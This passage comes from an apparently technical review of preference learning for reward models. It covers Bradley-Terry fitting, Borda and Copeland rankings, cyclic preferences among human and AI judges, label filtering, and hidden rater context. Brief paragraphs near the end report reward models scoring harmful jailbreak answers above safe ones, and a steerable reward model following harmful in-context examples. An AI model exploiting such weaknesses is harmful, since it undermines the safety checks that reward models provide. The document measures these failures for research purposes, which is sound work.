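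Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff and report that the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data, however, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the learner can always ignore the new ones. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from how the scores were fitted, for instance from too little data. Richer features still help, but once they separate the answers, the remaining error comes from restricting the learner to scores.

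### A simulation with added cycles

To observe the projection directly, Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial preferences with known scores, and then on a version with cycles added. To add a cycle among three items, they gave the first extra wins against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first, all in equal number. They kept the number of comparisons for each pair fixed. Each item therefore gained as many wins against one opponent as it lost to another. Its total did not change, so the projection had the same scores as before. They added up to 20 cycles for each context and averaged the results over five runs:

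| Comparisons | Score error, model holds | Score error, cycles added | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, cycles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approach the known values in both cases. In the last row, the score error is lower with cycles, but the difference is within the noise. The mean error in the pair probabilities falls to 0.028 when the Bradley-Terry model holds but is still 0.066 when it does not. A researcher who checked only whether the scores converge could not tell the two datasets apart.

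The scores converge to the original values only because the added wins balance under the researchers' sampling. If they had compared some pairs more often, with the same cyclic preferences, the gains and losses would not have cancelled and the scores would have converged to different values.

### Equal sampling ranks by average win rate

If judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit orders the options by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The proof uses the condition that predicted and actual wins match. Write σ for the logistic function. For every option a,

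sum over b of σ(r(a) - r(b)) = sum over b of P(a,b)

where both sums include a against itself, which counts as 1/2. The left side is F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum over b of σ(t - r(b)). F is the same function for every option, and it increases with t. An option therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its win rates have a higher sum.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result in 2024. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives another proof and warns that the result may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others. The shape of the curve also matters, because where it is flat, two options can have different scores but the same predicted win rate. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows such curves and recommends ranking by win rates instead of scores.

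The Borda order can contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C with 55% of the vote each, and everyone prefers B to C. There is no cycle, and A wins every majority vote it takes part in. But the win rates of A add up to 1.10, those of B to 1.45 and those of C to 0.45, so the fit puts B first:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
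|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

B might be the better choice for a system that must serve everyone, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours options with broad support in this way. A developer who wants such a compromise could choose the Borda count deliberately, but fitting the Bradley-Terry model applies the same rule even if the developer did not intend it.

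B's lead also depends on C, which almost nobody would choose as the best answer. If judges see pairs of answers drawn independently from a fixed policy, the proof above still works, but the fit ranks answers by their win rate against that policy. For this population, A ranks first only if the policy produces C less than 10% of the time. Above that share, B's unanimous wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A.

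Near-copies of C have the same effect as producing C more often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this sensitivity to clones among the known faults of the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, but without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

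### When judges overlook differences

A fit can also reverse a group's ranking even when everyone agrees on what is better. In Xing's model, each answer has a considered value, which a judge would assign after working through all the relevant information. The log-odds of a comparison equal the difference in value multiplied by the judge's attention to that difference. A close result may mean that two answers are nearly equal, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see.

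The earlier example, in which judges often miss that C is worse than A, comes from this model:

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

In each pair, most judges choose the better answer. But B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20, so with equal sampling the fit ranks B above A. It predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, while judges choose B over A 40% of the time. B gets the higher score because judges can easily see that it is better than C.

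A payoff function would keep A first here, since it estimates each pair separately, but it would not recover the considered values. Xing proves that if attention and habits, such as favouring the first answer shown, can vary freely from pair to pair, any values are compatible with the same choice probabilities. A researcher could not determine which values are right by collecting more labels of the same kind, and would need extra information, such as comparisons made with more time or help. The reversal is a constructed example.

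### When standard training still respects majorities

These failures seem hard to reconcile with the fact that reward models have helped developers train useful language models. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation based on two requirements from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Condorcet consistency requires a method to rank first any option that beats every other by majority. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, if such a ranking exists.

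They assume that judges compare every pair of answers to a prompt and that each pair gets exactly one label. The fit then meets both requirements. With one label per pair, equal sampling holds automatically, so the fit orders answers by their number of wins. Among n answers, one that beats all the others has n - 1 wins, and every other answer has at most n - 2. If the labels agree with a ranking, the numbers of wins run from n - 1 down to 0 in the same order. (A small penalty on squared scores, which keeps an undefeated answer's score finite, does not change this order.)

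In this theorem, each pair has only one label, so each majority is a single person's vote. In the earlier example, 55% of the population rank A, B, C and 45% rank B, C, A. If a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. The theorem holds for all of these datasets, yet the fit puts B first more often than A, even though A beats both B and C in a majority vote of the population. If one person labels all three pairs, A comes first 55% of the time, but then the fit only reproduces that person's ranking.

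A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of similar prompts each have answers of types A, B and C, and different people label the pairs. A network that treats these prompts alike fits the pooled labels, in which A beats B 55% of the time, and ranks B first, as in the earlier case. One label per pair therefore helps only if the network can fit each prompt separately, but developers want it to generalize across prompts so that it can score new answers.

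The assumption that judges compare every pair fits some datasets better than others. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 account of its training, in which labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and every pair in the ranking became a comparison. They argue that a second label for each pair would double the cost. Many public datasets have just two answers per prompt. For these, the theorem implies only that the winner of the single comparison gets the higher score.

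Their proof also assumes that each answer can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when scores must be weighted sums of features, pairwise majority consistency can fail even with equal numbers of comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this failure occurs for a broad family of convex losses, and that the fit may even rank an option above one that every voter prefers to it. In the counterexample, some weights would produce the majority ranking, but minimising the loss selects others, so the failure comes from the loss, unlike in the 45/45/10 case. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the likelihood with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose constraints can require the majority's choice in each pair to have the higher reward.

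Xiao and colleagues concede that standard training meets their two requirements for "largely incidental" reasons, since developers collect one label per pair to save money. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose replacing them with the majority label before fitting the model. The fit then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the 55/45 population, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. In rock-paper-scissors, all three options tie. Counting each pair once also removes the distortion from unequal sampling.

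This correction discards the size of each majority, so 51% support counts the same as unanimity and the fitted model no longer estimates preference probabilities. It also needs enough labels per pair to identify the majority. When 55% of people prefer A to B, a majority of a three-person panel favours A only 57% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270 labels on that pair.

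## How often people and AI judges have cyclic preferences

The distortions in the previous section matter only if real judges have cyclic preferences. Psychologists have tested people for cycles for decades, mostly with choices between gambles. Computer scientists have recently done the same for language models that act as judges. The published rates for AI judges range from 4% to 68%, largely because researchers count different things. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle in one triple out of four on average, so noise alone can produce a high rate.

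### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence about people comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He designed five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning 5 dollars to an 11/24 chance of winning 4 dollars. Each gamble has a 1/24 higher chance of winning than the one before it, and a prize 25 cents smaller. Tversky expected people's choices to form a cycle. Between neighbouring gambles, they would overlook the small difference in probability and choose the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the same people would choose the better chance, because the difference is too large to overlook.

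Each participant saw all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between, and had to pick one gamble every time. Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it in most trials of that pair, so a violation meant that one person's choices failed weak stochastic transitivity. He gave 18 students a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards a cycle. Because of this selection, the experiment could show that some people violate transitivity, but not how many.

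The choice of options adds a similar bias. *Testing Transitivity* explains that researchers start from a model that predicts cycles and then pick options for which it predicts one. Even so, later results conflict. *Risky decision making* (2016) cites three studies that failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and report that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way predicted by a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time.

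### Preferences that vary between occasions

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a violation. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that a person can fail Tversky's test without ever having a cyclic preference. In their example, a professor always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. Her three teaching days give the same three rankings as Condorcet's voters, so over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

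Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Suppose a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If a ranking lies behind every choice, both preferences hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, A also ranks above C. A person who chose A over C only 70% of the time could not be choosing in this way, even though the majority choices agree with the ranking A, B, C. The general condition is called the triangle inequality:

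P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

If everyone has a consistent ranking, the three probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2, which is the same as the three payoffs adding up to at most 1. The professor's probabilities add up to exactly 2. The probabilities in the rock-paper-scissors table from the first section add up to 2.4, so no population of people with consistent rankings could produce that table.

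Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. In the data they tested, significant violations of the triangle inequality were no more common than the 5% expected by chance. They attribute the apparent cycles to preferences that change between trials, and their model includes no random mistakes.

Passing this test does not prove that preferences are transitive. A person who has a cyclic preference a third of the time, and otherwise draws one of the six rankings at random, has a sum of exactly 2 and passes. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the mixture model, in which a person draws a new ranking for every choice, with one in which preferences stay fixed within a block of trials and answers vary because of random errors. Under the second model, researchers can look for cycles in whole patterns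 of answers instead of in average frequencies.

For psychologists, the dispute is about whether people are rational. A learner who fits scores faces the same difficulty whichever side is right, because the fit depends only on the choice probabilities. No scores can reproduce the professor's majority choices, even though knowing the day of the week would remove the cycle.

Counting cycles can also mislead, because a single departure from a perfect ranking can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle of three (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If the person instead prefers 0 to 101, there are a hundred cycles of three, one for each number in between.

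### People judging language model answers

Choosing between gambles is very different from choosing between chatbot answers, and there is much less evidence about how often people's preferences between answers form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) includes 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but it tested only AI judges for cycles. None of the studies of AI judges discussed here gives a cycle rate for people who judged the same answers. The closest evidence is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, which found a small cyclic part but did not establish that any majorities form a cycle.

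*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analyses votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should sacrifice. The votes fit a mixture of three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favours sparing doctors and executives at their expense, and the third has the remaining 15%. If people followed these rankings without error, the 59% group would decide every pair, so no majority cycle could occur despite the disagreement. Without such errors, a cycle is possible only if no single ranking has a majority.

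### Rates for AI judges

There is more data on AI judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. They computed each preference from the probabilities the judge gave the two answers, averaged over both orders of presentation. Jahan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash on long answers, asking for each judgment three times and taking the majority. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used two Llama-3 models as judges on UltraFeedback, and Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, used Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval.

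| Judge | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | The three averaged preferences contradict one another | 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 20.9% to 22.9% of instructions |
| GPT-4o | A over B, B over C and C over A | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Same | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same | 15.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | A over B and B over C, but not A over C | 7.6% of samples |
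| Llama-3 8B | Same | 10.8% of samples |
| Qwen2.5-Max | The answer belongs to a group linked by a cycle | 68.0% of answers |

The last figure looks high because it counts answers instead of triples. Yu and colleagues compare seven answers to each question in both orders. If the judge's choice changes with the order, they record a tie, and they let a chain of preferences pass through a tie in either direction. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its choice between the top and bottom answers depends on which it reads first. A chain then runs from the top answer down to the bottom one and back up through the tie, so all seven count as non-transitive even though no three of them form a strict cycle.

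The other rates are easier to compare, but they still come from different questions and answers. All eight judges are older models, released between 2023 and 2025.

A judge can have a low cycle rate without being accurate. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. The three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested each agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time, although their cycle rates differed by a factor of three.

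### Near-ties, forced choices and answer order

Xu and colleagues chose groups of three chatbots according to how far apart they were in quality. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, had cyclic preferences for 4.0% of instructions when the gaps were large and 8.5% when all three chatbots were close. With 805 instructions, sampling error is unlikely to explain this difference, though each figure comes from a single group of three chatbots. Across all groups of three from a set of 20 chatbots, the rate was again highest where the gaps were smallest.

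Noisy scores would also produce this pattern. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and labels each pair once. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.86 each, the labels form a cycle about 4% of the time. If both probabilities are 0.79, the rate is about 8%. The rates for GPT-4-Turbo are therefore not evidence against scores, though some of the cycles may be genuine.

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles for 21% to 23% of instructions, whether the chatbots were close or far apart. This is near the 25% expected if each preference were decided by a coin toss. For more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the model's three preferences. Most of its cycles probably came from choosing answers by position.

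GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, produced fewer cycles on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences, but some remained, so answer order doesn't explain all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applies different criteria in different comparisons. Averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order.

Forcing a choice between equally good answers may also cause cycles. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Four language models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. When the models scored the same answers separately, they gave both answers in a pair the same score 85% to 93% of the time. A judge that picks a winner from such a pair must rely on something other than the stated criterion,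 such as a confident tone. If it relies on different features for different pairs, its preferences can form a cycle.

Xu and colleagues found that letting AI judges declare a tie increased both cycles and sensitivity to order. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it raised the rate of cycles for Qwen2.5-Max from 68% to 77%. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering reduced its sensitivity to order but also led to more cycles.

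Many of these cycles disappear when researchers average over instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the overall win rates of the 20 chatbots, but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo was even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%. Rankings also depended on the opponent used to measure win rates, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank across all 20 opponents. Bradley-Terry scores may therefore be only slightly inaccurate for a leaderboard, but a reward model has to rank answers to a single prompt, where cycles occur at the higher rates in the table.

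### A test against any single ranking

Researchers can tell cyclic preferences from noise by repeating judgments, but not from the raw rate of cycles alone. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B from 2026, to compare every pair among 50 items. The four tasks were to judge which joke is funnier, whom a driverless car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers repeated each comparison with four prompts and in both orders.

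They measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A should beat C at least 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 28 percentage points. To estimate how large the average shortfall would be if the items had a single ranking, they fitted an increasing curve that converts differences in average win rate into win probabilities, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

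The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one in almost every case. It remained significantly larger when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt and order separately, so neither prompt nor order explains the excess. The typical excess varied widely, with 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ranking with independent noise can explain the choices is a little too strong, because their test also assumes that all items are equally noisy. If a model is much less certain about some items than others, its win rates can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if a single ranking produces them. A violation is also not necessarily a cycle, as the example with 60%, 88% and 60% shows. But the study does include real cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather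 than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

One proposed explanation is that each AI model switches between several consistent rankings. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But in nine of the 28 combinations of AI model and task, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking, even though the test had rejected a single ranking there too, so something else must cause those violations. Checking the triangle inequality would test the proposal directly, since no mixture of rankings can violate it.

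The tasks with correct answers show that a stable inconsistency need not reflect competing values. In two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver is the third-largest of the 50 cities, but in the main one it is 41st. Among triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. This inconsistency is an error about Denver's size, which a developer would have no reason to preserve in a payoff function.

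### Removing cyclic labels from training data

Some developers treat inconsistent labels as mistakes and delete them before training, as Yu and colleagues do with cycles. Qwen2.5-Max compares the answers to each question, and a program finds groups of answers linked by cycles. The program ranks the answers in each group by number of wins, counting equal numbers as ties, and removes every label that disagrees with the ranking. This removes about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge answers from the remaining labels.

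The share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64.3% for judges trained on all the labels to 50.5% for those trained on the filtered ones. Deleting a random 20% of the labels instead made little difference overall, so the improvement comes from which labels the program removes. Filtering clearly made the judges more consistent, but there is little evidence that it made them more accurate. Their agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, and because the human test set has about 2,500 labels, each of these two rates has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Testing both versions on the same questions makes the estimated difference somewhat more precise.

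The method works best on isolated mistakes. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers correctly but prefers the last to the first. The first and second answers then have five wins each, and the sixth and seventh have one each. The program removes the mistaken label and the correct labels for the two tied pairs, so it loses three of the 21 pairs.

It does worse when the cycle is real. Yu and colleagues themselves describe three answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness:

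| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | best | middle | worst |
| **B** | middle | worst | best |
| **C** | worst | best | middle |

A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Each answer wins once, so the program treats all three as tied and deletes every label. Those labels are valid, and a payoff function could have fit them. Deleting them also makes the remaining data more compatible with scores than the judge's preferences are, so a later test would overstate how well the Bradley-Terry model fits those preferences.

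In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered comparisons on a much larger scale without looking for cycles, keeping 26 million of the 40 million they collected. In the automatic stage, which handled most of the data, they kept a label only if it agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified comparisons and with either a second reward model or a group of language models. Because a reward model gives each answer one score, it can agree with at most two of the three labels in a cycle, so this kind of filter removes at least one label from every cycle.

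Their best model trained on the filtered data had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding discarded comparisons with the labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6, so many public labels are evidently wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, 12 million unfiltered comparisons brought no improvement over the small starting set.

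These results do not show that the cyclic labels were wrong. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the better of two answers or the best of several, and they do not test whether it can represent a cycle. They also reward agreement with the recorded choice, so a model that no longer represents a minority's preferences may score no lower. In Condorcet's example, every label is an honest report of someone's preference, but any filter based on scores has to delete some of the labels.

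Collecting new labels before deleting the old ones would help distinguish cycles that arise by chance from cyclic preferences. When three labels form a cycle, three new labels repeat it only 4% of the time if the true preferences are the Bradley-Terry ones from the first section, but about half the time if they are those of the rock-paper-scissors table. If an AI judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the new labels have to come from a different wording, order or judge.

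## When preferences depend on the context, the rater or the way the pair is shown

Some cycles disappear once the learner has more information about each comparison, such as the day on which the professor in the previous section chose a meeting place. If the dataset records the day, the learner can include it in the context x. Otherwise, the learner can only fit preferences averaged over days. The same is true of anything else that affects a label, such as the judge's identity and criteria, the order of the answers and which other answers are available.

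### Context that the dataset records

The least-squares guarantee places no restriction on x, so x can include a stated criterion or a user profile as well as the prompt. The bound is still 16 × log(|G|/δ)/n, but the class G has to be larger. Suppose a million functions are enough for one criterion, and the learner picks a separate function for each of ten criteria. The class then contains 10^60 functions, and with 10,000 comparisons the bound rises from 0.027 to 0.23. Sharing structure between criteria makes this increase smaller. *RewardAnything* (2025), for example, gives a reward model the criterion as a written principle, so that it can apply what it learned from one principle to another. Recording the context also makes it easier to fit the preferences with a score, because the score only has to match the preferences within each context.

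In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use context of this kind. They had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two answers and two contexts that reverse which answer is preferred. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context calls for nutritional and historical facts and the other for the effect on the food industry. A model that ignores the context can get only half of these comparisons right.

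| Model | No context | One-sentence criterion | Described scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same Mistral model, trained on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The trained model had an advantage here because its training data came from the same process. On a dataset that other researchers built, training raised its accuracy less, from 67.9% to 78.7%. Some models largely ignored the context. When the instructions asked for bad answers, Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with people's original preferences in 70% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed in 39%.

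If the learner has to guess the context, the error has two sources. Write c for the true context, c′ for the guess and ĝ for the estimated payoff. Then

|g(c) - ĝ(c′)| ≤ |g(c) - ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) - ĝ(c′)|

The first term on the right is the prediction error in the true context, and the second is the effect of guessing the context wrong. Pitis and colleagues state this bound for score gaps, but it also holds for payoffs. A wrong guess matters only if the estimated preference differs between the guessed and true contexts.

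A few labels from a user can be enough for a useful guess at that user's preferences. GPT-4 Turbo labelled comparisons according to five invented user profiles, then inferred each profile from a sample of those labels. The trained model's average accuracy was 53% without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two labels, 76% with one inferred from 32 labels and 80% with the true profile. Real people may be harder to summarise than invented profiles.

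More recent judges can respond strongly to a stated criterion. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), changing one criterion moved a judge's preference by 4.58 log-odds on average over 398 pairs, enough to turn an even match into a 99% preference. But *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion contradicted the choice the model would have made without it.

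The context can also be a set of labelled examples. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) followed them with up to 89% accuracy. Reward models that are fixed after training cannot do this. A developer who uses a steerable model therefore has to control who supplies the examples. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model uses a person's history, by swapping its labels without changing the answers and seeing whether the prediction reverses.

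### Context that nobody recorded

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. Suppose a share p(z) of the comparisons comes from judges of type z, whose payoff is g_z(a,b). The average label for the pair is then

g(a,b) = sum over z of p(z) × g_z(a,b)

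Least squares estimates this average payoff with the same guarantee as before, because the proof uses only the mean of the label. However, the mix of rater types must be the same for every pair. If experts label A against B and novices label B against C, the two payoffs describe different populations, and combining them may produce a cycle that neither population's preferences contain.

Fitting one set of scores to all judges can fail even when each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the judges have the scores behind the report's first table, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled probabilities are 0.65 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.72 for A over C. Scores that match the first two predict 0.78 for the third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not in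 general a Bradley-Terry model. The pooled preferences here contain no cycle, but groups with conflicting rankings can produce one, as Condorcet's voters do.

The fit then depends on which answers the judges see, as it does whenever scores cannot match the preferences. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers the fit scores higher.

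An average payoff does not measure average benefit, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the 80% of users with high incomes always choose the answer without this information and the 20% with low incomes always choose the answer with it, the payoff of including it is -0.6. If including it is worth -1 to each high-income student and 10 to each low-income student, the average benefit is 1.2. If it is worth only 2 to each low-income student, the average benefit is -0.4. The labels are the same in both cases, so neither a payoff fit nor a score fit can distinguish them.

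If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, those with stronger preferences label more consistently, so the labels carry some information about preference strength. But Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average score. Suppose two thirds of judges prefer a to b with probability 0.85 and the rest with probability 0.01. Then a wins 57% of the time, but the average score gap is 0.38 in favour of b. The labels would look the same if all judges preferred a with probability 0.57, but the gap would be 0.28 in favour of a.

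Sometimes the hidden context is the labelling instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset where half the labels are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. The rate was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels.

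The simplest remedy is to record which instructions each judge received. When those records are missing, one proposal is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves. In the best version, ranking answers by the low end of their distributions cut the share of harmful choices to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

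### What anonymous labels leave out

If a pair splits the labels evenly, the judges may be wavering, divided into two camps or unable to see a difference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the average payoff. Two additional measurements distinguish the explanations, asking the same judge twice and allowing judges to abstain:

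| Explanation for an even split | Same judge gives two different answers | Judges who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge wavers | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm preferences | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody sees a difference | 50% | 100% |

Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the payoff across judges. The probability that two labels for a pair agree is τ/2 higher when they come from the same judge than when they come from different judges. Suppose experts have a payoff of 0.6 for a pair and novices have -0.6, with equal numbers of each. Then τ is 0.36. Two judges chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, while one judge asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time. With 100 judges who each label the pair twice, the standard error of τ is about 0.09, so a value of 0.36 would be about four standard errors above zero.

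This calculation assumes that judges answer afresh the second time. Judges who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the disagreement look more persistent than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, where this problem does not arise.

Collecting more labels on one pair doesn't reveal which preferences the same people hold. Suppose half of one population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another population, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish them. Asking people to choose the best of all three answers can distinguish them, because nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks C. Recording which labels come from the same judge also works, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C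 in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second.

MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports a proof of a general version of this result: two-way comparisons alone give no information about such correlations, but rankings of three options do. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue for three-way feedback when the types of judges are unknown. However, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, show that choices from varying sets of options only partly determine how common each ranking is.

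A learner can still fit several rankings to pooled comparisons if it assumes a form for each ranking. Chawla and colleagues did this with mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. On artificial data that met this assumption, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The result depends on the assumption, because no method could recover the rankings from pooled labels for the two populations above.

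### When the mix of judges changes

A payoff fit describes the population that supplied the labels. If the labels come from equal numbers of the experts and novices above, the average payoff is 0. If 80% of the system's users are experts, the true average payoff among users is 0.8 × 0.6 - 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The squared error is 0.13, nearly five times the bound of 0.027 from the earlier example, and more labels from the same population would not reduce it. With two groups, the error before squaring is the change in one group's share from raters to users, multiplied by the difference between the groups' payoffs, here 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36.

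If the dataset records each judge's group, the learner can correct the error by weighting the labels. Experts make up 50% of the data and 80% of the users, so each of their labels gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each novice label gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Weighted least squares then estimates 0.36. Weighting reduces precision, so 10,000 weighted labels give about the same precision as 7,400 labels sampled from the user population. It cannot correct for a group that supplied no labels.

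The learner cannot make this correction without records of the groups, because the anonymous labels would look the same if every judge had a payoff of 0. In that case, the true payoff would still be 0 after the change.

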